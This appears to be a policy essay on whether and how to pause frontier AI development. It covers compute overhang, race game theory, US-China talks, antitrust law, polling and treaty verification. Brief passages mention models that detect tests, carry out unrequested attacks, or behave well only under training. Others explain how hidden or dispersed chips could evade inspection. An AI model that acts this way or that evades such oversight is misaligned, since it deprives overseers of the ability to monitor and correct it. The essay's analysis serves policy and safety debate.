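Halting development could itself be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that earlier studies treated stagnation as perfectly safe, which is wrong if a risky technology already exists. In that case, faster development can lower the total risk because it brings technologies that improve safety sooner and makes society rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

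This is a better argument against halting technology in general than against an AI pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version makes the claim for acceleration that favours no particular sector, whereas an AI pause stops one technology and lets vaccines and cleaner energy continue. So it matters whether frontier AI would mostly add to the danger or reduce it. Carl Shulman also doubted the link between wealth and safety when discussing an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The AI race looks much the same, since companies with plenty of money to spend on safety still fear falling behind.

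### The jump when a pause ends

The size of the compute overhang that a pause leaves is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a developer can double it with twice as many chips or with a method that needs half as many. If chip capacity grows by a factor h each year and efficiency by a factor a, then after t years effective compute has grown by

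(h × a)ᵗ.

Suppose that each year chip capacity grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 7.5 times. A six-month pause then makes the next training run about 2.7 times larger than it would have been, and a two-year pause makes it about 56 times larger. The danger is that developers skip the steps in between, even though they have no more compute at any given date than they would have had without a pause. A company that would have trained a new model every six months, increasing effective compute 2.7 times each time, would instead make one jump of 7.5 times after a six-month pause.

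Both growth rates are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. Gan's model of a pause between two countries assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The researcher Nora Belrose instead used chip performance per dollar, which doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Her rate is much slower because it leaves out growth in the number of chips.

| Assumption | Overhang after six months | Overhang after two years |
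|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.5 times a year, algorithms 3 times | 2.7 times | 56 times |
| Chips grow 4 times a year, algorithms 3 times | 3.5 times | 144 times |
| Chip production stops, algorithms improve 3 times a year | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Chips grow 2.5 times a year, algorithms stop improving | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |
| Only the price of chip performance improves, at Belrose's rate | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |

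The first row probably overstates the overhang, because a pause would slow both kinds of growth. Companies buy some chips for frontier training and would buy fewer if they could not use them for that. Researchers also need to test new training methods on large models, and a pause would forbid those tests. But customers would keep paying for existing models, and companies could later use the chips that run those models for training. No one knows how much of the stock one developer could gather for a single run.

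Halting chip production would cut the two-year overhang from 56 times to 9 times, and developers would have no new stock of chips to use when the pause ended. Switching factories to inference-only chips, as the October 2026 proposal suggests, would have much the same effect on training. Algorithms would still improve, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into efficiency. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a halt at a few factories.

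Governments could also lift a pause gradually. After the two-year pause in the first row, they might raise the permitted effective compute 15-fold each year, twice the underlying growth rate of 7.5-fold. The limit would take almost six years to catch up. This avoids a single enormous jump, but Belrose (2023) points out in *AI pause will likely backfire* that development would still be faster during those years than without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would follow such a careful schedule.

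Belrose fears sudden jumps because they leave people little time to notice and correct a model's faults. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can use the older, well-tested one to help check the newer. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps. But she also argues that progress is gradual by default because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, which would also soften the jump after a short pause. An overhang of 2.7 times is less than half of what one ordinary year adds in the example. A factor of 56 is much more worrying, so supporters of a long pause have a strong reason to include chips in it.

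The overhang also reduces the number of lives a pause would lose. If development catches up quickly afterwards, a year's pause delays new medicine by less than a year. Critics can argue that people would lose a full year of benefits, or that developers would make up the lost time in a dangerous rush, but both objections cannot fully hold at once.

### When only the careful stop

Belrose wrote her essay for the same 2023 debate as Barnett and Manheim. She asked readers to judge the pause that governments would probably adopt rather than the one campaigners would impose on the world if they could. She thought it highly unlikely that every important country would join, and expected one or more Western countries to pause while the rest carried on.

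Belrose expected careful people to obey a pause and reckless ones to try to evade it. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad. The researchers least concerned about safety would work remotely for companies in countries without a pause, whose governments would try to attract investment and get ahead. Lawful companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As outsiders caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow, and governments would probably end it suddenly, which is how an overhang does the most damage. She granted that some of these predictions were probably wrong.

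An example with invented numbers shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose that powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful developer builds it first and a 30% chance if a careless one does, and that the careful developer is 70% likely to be first. The overall risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. Now suppose the careful developer pauses and uses the time to halve its own risk to 5%. If it is still 70% likely to be first, the overall risk falls to 12.5%. If its chance of being first drops to 40%, the overall risk rises to 20%. At 56%, the pause leaves the overall risk unchanged. A pause by one side can therefore help or harm, depending on how much of its lead it gives up.

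A short halt might give up less than Belrose feared. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a halted leader. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he adds that leads are now only a few months and that it is unclear who is ahead. A lead of that size leaves room for a halt of several weeks, but not several years.

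Another reply is that campaigners never wanted a one-sided pause. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported a halt to large training runs through a multilateral agreement centred on countries and international corporations. Belrose's prediction that laboratories would flee abroad is no objection to this if the agreement includes the countries they would flee to. In the comments on Belrose's essay, one reader described a pause as a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. She replied that calling it a stop-gap did not guarantee that regulation would follow, and asked whether a pause without such regulation would be worse than no pause. Supporters of a national pause need to answer this, and the simplest way would be to make the pause expire on a stated date unless other countries join.

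Belrose also thought a pause would harm safety research, because researchers could only test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing like a general system to study and, in her view, produced mostly theory that did not last. This was a good argument in 2023, and Amodei now gives much the same reason for having ignored the open letter. It is weaker in 2026, because current models can recognise tests and carry out attacks nobody asked for, so researchers would have real misbehaviour to study if development paused at today's level.

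Belrose's optimism about alignment has held up less well. Developers can read and change every parameter of a model, which no parent can do with a child's brain. She argued that training would therefore almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan does nothing to earn good ratings. A commenter replied that a model might learn to behave well in the situations used in training but still harm people in others, and that researchers could not yet distinguish such a model from a safe one. This is a serious worry now that models can often detect when they are being tested. If alignment is harder than Belrose believed, researchers need more time, which strengthens the case for a pause, but it is also more dangerous for a careless developer to gain the lead.

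Belrose put the burden of proof on those who want a pause, since governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of her essay answered that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI has a significant one need not accept that burden. The reply is fair, but if a pause could itself increase the chance of catastrophe, its supporters still have to show that it would not, however dangerous AI is.

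Bostrom adds that a pause could shift AI development to less careful hands even within a single country. If the pause exempts national security, work may move, legally, from companies to the armed forces, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses.

In a note added to her essay, Belrose says she would oppose even a worldwide pause that worked, because enforcing it would require a form of global government that could become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom lists the same danger. How serious it is depends on what inspectors have to watch. Monitoring a handful of chip factories and giant data centres requires far less power over ordinary people than finding everyone who owns more than eight advanced chips.

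## Would companies, governments and voters agree to a pause?

A pause would be much less dangerous if every leading developer stopped at the same time than if only one did. Each developer might prefer a joint pause to a race and still refuse to stop, because stopping is only safe if the others stop too.

### Why rivals race

In a simple model with invented numbers, two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins the race safely gets 10, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a country that races alone is certain to win. If both pause, they share the benefits of slower progress and get 5 each. But a winner may lose control of its system, in which case each country loses 20.

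If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control, a country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and its paused rival can expect −2. If both race, each can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. The table gives A's payoff first.

| 10% chance of losing control | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| A races | 7, −2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 7 instead of 5, and if B races, A gets 2.5 instead of −2. The same is true for B, so both race, and each gets half of what it would have had if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

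Now raise the chance of losing control to 20%.

| 20% chance of losing control | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, so neither country has a reason to break a joint pause. This happens once the risk of losing control exceeds one in six. If losing control meant a loss of 90 instead of 20, a 5% risk would be enough. But racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so the two countries can also end up in a race that neither wants.

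For a joint pause to hold, each side must believe that the danger is this high and that its rival believes so too. A rival that puts the risk at 10% will race whatever the other side does, and the other side's best response is to race as well. Each side also needs to be confident that the other has stopped. At a 20% risk, a country should pause only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will, but at a 30% risk it needs to be only 47% sure. Greater danger reduces the trust a pause needs, though both sides would still want some way to verify compliance.

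The players could also be companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a more detailed version of this game. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused.

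Racing also makes a state faster. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − P) − 1,

where s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology.

In the harshest rivalry, where the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), two equal states can keep a joint pause only if they think a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Below that ratio, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a race are both stable, as in the second table, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. Reducing the winner's advantage (W) to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8.

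The thresholds change a good deal when one state is ahead. This table shows the lowest value of C at which each state pauses, calculated from the paper's formulas for three sizes of lead.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
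| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 95% | Any cost | 3.9 | Any cost |

The side that is behind in AI development is harder to persuade to pause, because it will probably lose if both sides are careful. If the lead is large enough, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but a laggard that doesn't fear catastrophe enough races to overtake it.

Even 3.9 looks like a low threshold for a government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. It is low partly because, in this model, pausing removes all the danger and the only drawback is slower development. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A moratorium would forbid building it, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe by developing it more slowly. The model therefore fits careful development better than a halt.

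The paper also uses one number, s, for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. As one would expect, if the danger falls from 15% to 5%, two equal states need a higher C to keep a joint pause (2.9 instead of 1.6). Oddly, though, the C at which a state would pause alone drops from 8.9 to 5.2, because its rival now gains less speed by racing.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model. Each state chooses only once, although real governments could change course during the race. They also treat each state as a single actor, although a president facing an election may prefer short-term gains. They expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

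They see grounds for optimism in governments' growing fear of losing control, which raises C. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes. However, most of their examples of government action come from 2023 and 2024, and the current US president has since called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

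### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Soon after the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed out that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is good evidence that Chinese companies would carry on if only American ones stopped. The United States would then be the country in the payoff tables that pauses alone and gets the worst result.

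How much the United States would lose by pausing depends on its lead, and public claims about the lead are vague. President Trump says that the country is leading "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that it is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, but that doesn't mean its models are equally far behind. If the lead is only the few months that Bostrom estimated, the United States could pause only briefly without losing it. If Trump is right, it could pause for much longer, so protecting the lead would be a weak reason to refuse any slowdown.

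The administration is also trying to lengthen that lead. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Roussel and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes it safer for the United States to pause alone but harder to persuade China to join. Amodei's proposed chip controls involve the same trade-off.

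The Chinese government talks about cooperation more readily than the American one. In July, President Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of international cooperation" on AI and urged countries to use open-source models, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that in November he told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China Daily, a state newspaper, said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" and dismissed Amodei's pacing plan as a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

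None of these statements includes a promise to slow the training of Chinese models. A country that is behind in AI benefits from open models and shared research whether or not it fears superintelligence, so Xi's words are weak evidence of what he would sign. An American offer of mutual limits would be a much better test, but Trump's position rules that out for now.

### What governments have agreed to

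Trump rejected a slowdown in September, within days of Amodei's first essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that his government would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". He sounded milder after the trip, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

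At home, his administration relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in late September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. On 3 December, officials and the companies set its first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and an independent committee of its board should review compliance by the end of January. These steps could help a later pause because the companies would already have auditors, but they don't require any company to slow down.

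US talks with China on AI have moved in small steps. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a government dialogue on AI, and officials held the first one in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. China replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

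Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Its aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met for an hour and also discussed trade and nuclear weapons. The main AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. But it only limits how armies use AI, and both countries can still train whatever models they like.

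McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Governments that may not hear about accidents at home are not yet ready to inspect each other's data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

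### Does competition law forbid a joint pause?

Any company could in principle pause alone without waiting for its government, as Anthropic did in November. An agreement between several companies to pause is legally much riskier, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that US courts apply one of two tests to agreements between rivals. If rivals agree simply to restrict output, the agreement is illegal whatever its effects, and a safety motive is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. A promise that "we will collectively slow capability development" risks being judged under the first test. Companies that fund safety research together while each sets its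 own timetable have a much better chance of being judged under the second. Existing laws give some joint research partial protection.

Lawyers disagree about which antitrust test would apply to a pacing agreement. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about slowing down instead of shared safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition, so the law protects such agreements. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and cites a competition case in which the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required.

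On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers across the country, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. They accept that one company may slow down for safety, but allege that the companies agreed to do so together, which would leave subscribers with worse products for the same price. The companies' leaders had publicly supported Amodei's essay, and the plaintiffs would have to show that this support amounted to an agreement.

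AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies want protection from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thinks current law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He mentioned a 2014 policy that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, that policy covers technical warnings and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

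Congress could avoid most of the problem by ordering the pause itself, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. A law would not satisfy every rival, however. The French developer Mistral accuses "some incumbents" of pushing for regulation that favours them, and a badly written law could favour incumbents as easily as a private agreement could.

### What voters want

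In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said AI is moving too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). They may not all want a pause, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a survey from the same month in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down.

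Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. In a Data for Progress poll, two-thirds of likely voters and 63% of the Republicans among them supported the proposal by Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. When a Quinnipiac University poll let people choose between pausing, slowing, carrying on and speeding up, only 30% chose a pause, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

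The two polls differ in other ways. Data for Progress surveyed only likely voters, and some of them may have cared mainly about the ban on superintelligence. Still, the gap most likely exists because many people prefer a slowdown to a pause but would accept a pause if the alternative were nothing. Surveys that ask only about superintelligence also find clear majorities for restricting it. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports one such result, from a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

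| Poll | Sample and date | What people were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 1,118 Americans, September 2023 | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Americans, published October 2025 | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
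| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Views on stopping or slowing AI | Most would slow it; very few would stop it |
| AP-NORC | Adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Americans, autumn 2026 | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | 30% pause it, 47% slow it, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |

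Support for the China argument also depends on how the question is worded. Most people in the CBS survey thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and 69% in the Quinnipiac poll called it important to keep competing. Yet 81% in the same poll said that safety should come before staying in the lead. In the 2023 survey, a majority rejected each of five versions of the argument that America had better get there before China. People like the idea of beating China when a question mentions no trade-off, but most put safety first when they have to choose. In arguing against a slowdown, Trump is asking them to put the lead first.

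Telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes little effort, so votes are better evidence of how much people care. In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report, though some were presumably worried about their electricity bills. The Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, although only 23% of people in the AP-NORC poll had trusted them to handle AI better than the Republicans would. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a pause, it would also need four Republican senators and Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House.

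## How could a pause be enforced and checked?

Two governments could both want a pause but be unable to start one because neither could tell whether the other had stopped. Three recent designs try to solve this problem. A draft treaty of November 2025 would cap training compute and put inspectors in data centres. The "hardwired pause" of October 2026 would have factories make new chips that could run existing models but not train new ones. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China audit each other during a five-year pause. The audits would work only if each country could discover a breach in time to respond.

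All three rely on the scale of frontier training. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, at a site larger than Central Park, to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Hiding a site like that, or disguising its purpose for months, is much harder than hiding a single computer.

### A cap on training, with inspectors

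Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, wrote the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban those above 10²⁴.

This cap is a hundredth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act and about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Scher and colleagues are unsure how little computing power would be dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Members could change the cap later.

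To enforce the cap, governments would first need to find the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. That is twice the limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, the rule would affect few private individuals.

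Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first this would require continuous physical access. The members would develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted uses.

An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Each country could also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, since neither is likely to fully trust a shared inspectorate. A country that broke the rules or refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans, and lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. If these penalties failed, the members would disrupt its attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want such strong measures against outsiders because they estimate that a pause by the United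 States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### What 1,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100s from the inspectors, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. In a day they perform

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²² operations,

so they reach the cap of 10²⁴ in 29 days. At the 2025 price, these chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could easily afford.

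| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the legal limit without monitoring) | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 32,000 | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 90 days |

The hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but a model trained with that much compute would be far behind today's best. To reach 10²⁶, the same chips would have to run undetected for eight years. The low cap therefore gives inspectors a long time to catch a breach before it produces a frontier model, while a cap set at today's frontier would give them almost none.

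The last row is the worrying one, and it is plausible. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal against chip smuggling, cites an estimate that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached countries under US export restrictions in the three months to July 2025. At the 2025 price, $1 billion would buy 32,000 H100s, though smuggled chips presumably cost more. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Investigators in such cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

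Smuggling chips was easier than cheating on the treaty would be for a government, because export controls govern a chip's sale and nobody checks where it ends up. But the smuggled chips would already be missing when any census began. *The Closing Window* concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Scher and colleagues propose searching for the old ones with every method available to intelligence agencies, though some chips would surely escape. Losing a few thousand would threaten the treaty far less than losing 100,000.

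A cheat could also spread an illegal training run over many sites. The limit of 16 chips applies to each location, so 63 buildings could hold 1,000 chips without any one of them needing a monitor or looking suspicious. Training over ordinary internet connections wastes some of the chips' time, but even at half the efficiency they would reach the cap in about two months.

The best defence is again to track chips from the factory, because a cheat would have to buy or divert 63 batches. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that diverting chips, for example during transport, gets easier when a cheat needs fewer of them, but it finds no cluster size at which tracking stops working. That conclusion is reasonable for new chips but less reassuring for chips that were never registered.

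### Better algorithms and the policing of research

Even if inspectors found every chip, better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap. If they triple the efficiency of training each year, as in the earlier overhang example, then after t years a legal run at the cap is worth

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

at today's efficiency. After four years that comes to about 8 × 10²⁵, roughly 80 times the original cap.

The members could lower the cap to compensate, but it would soon conflict with the other rules. After four years it would have to be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips can reach in 22 days. After eight years, it would have to be so low that a single H100 could reach it in under five days. The agreement would then have to cover private offices and perhaps homes.

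This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Even imperfect restrictions could be useful. If they cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap would have to fall only fivefold in four years, and 16 chips would need about a year to reach it.

Restrictions on research would still be difficult to enforce. The draft treaty relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and other methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could also examine what runs on monitored chips. Software could check that every algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, without showing inspectors the code. Researchers can have ideas without a computer, but they usually need one to test them.

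This check cannot detect experiments in a secret data centre. It also has to account for AI models that can do research themselves. A company could run such a model on monitored chips, officially to serve customers, and ask it to invent a better training method. Many companies already use automatic filters to detect forbidden requests, and adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the filter covered every relevant cluster would be much harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

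The restrictions would intrude on people who have never built a frontier model. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would forbid only work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. But they expect that the list of forbidden work may grow, and much ordinary machine learning research makes training cheaper. If a graduate student found a way to train a medical model with half the compute, the method might be just as useful to someone violating the treaty.

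They admit that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the risk is smaller than on the present course. The treaty would also deprive people of useful AI and impose costs on industry, and it could expose company secrets to inspectors. If large data centres were inspected but research was not policed, the cap would weaken every year.

### Chips that cannot train

The hardwired pause is meant to reduce the need for inspectors by making most chips useless for prohibited training. Training repeatedly changes a model's parameters, while inference only reads them, so a chip designed for inference can leave out operations that training needs. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the parameters of one approved model into the chip.

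Such chips already exist. Taalas, a chip company, stores a model's parameters in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed when the chip is made, and uses a small amount of ordinary fast memory for the conversation in progress. According to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, this greatly reduces power consumption. Few customers want a chip that can run only one model while developers replace their models every few months. A pause would remove that drawback, because the approved model would stay near the frontier for years. But a dangerous flaw in the model would be harder to correct, because its developer could not update the parameters on the chips.

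Governments could enforce a pause at a few points in the chip supply chain. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint published in English, that only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and that shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. High-purity quartz comes from a handful of places, and refined rare earths come from only a few countries. No other company can match TSMC's scale in the packaging that joins processors to their memory.

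China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain. Fithian says it can make the second-best kind of lithography machine, but only with foreign components. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complicated. A new manufacturing method that did not need such factories would undermine the whole design, though *The Closing Window* treats this possibility as speculative.

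The older chips are a bigger problem, because millions already exist and the new ones would take time to produce. Under the designers' plan, governments would first register the great majority of the older chips. Fithian expects good records, because companies that buy $10 million worth of computers almost always report the purchase to claim the tax deduction. Inspectors would then verify that the registered chips were set up to make training difficult. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would retire the old ones, and the owners would lose little if the replacements ran approved models more cheaply.

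Tax records are a good way to find companies that want a deduction, but not smugglers or governments that are hiding chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a complete enough census.

The US government could begin enforcing a pause before any new chips existed. Lifland and colleagues suggest a temporary rule requiring companies to use all their computing power for serving inference to outside customers until the government has rules that let training resume. The rule would be simple to write, and officials could check compliance by comparing a company's chips with the service its customers received.

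Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed the risk of AI catastrophe for the US government, doubts that anyone could verify a halt in China soon. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to do so with confidence does not yet exist. Fithian agrees that the tools are unfinished, but he thinks even imperfect ones could detect cheating on the scale needed to move beyond Astra. He says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, and that a cheat would have to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing the world that the chips were earning money by answering customers' questions.

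The reason for a decade is that once governments had retired the old chips, a country that wanted to resume would have nothing to train on. It would first have to restart chip production, which other countries could see. After an ordinary pause, by contrast, every data centre could resume training the same day. The designers add that states would be playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats may gain briefly and then lose the benefits of cooperation for years.

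Better algorithms could undermine this forecast. If 100,000 chips are enough for a frontier model today and efficiency improves by 26% a year, a cheater would still need 10,000 chips after ten years. If efficiency tripled every year, two would be enough. That second figure is unrealistic, since the faster rate was measured while companies were spending billions on experiments and would be unlikely to last ten years without them. But the gap is so large that any ten-year forecast depends mostly on how fast research advances. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that more efficient training would also make cheating easier to hide.

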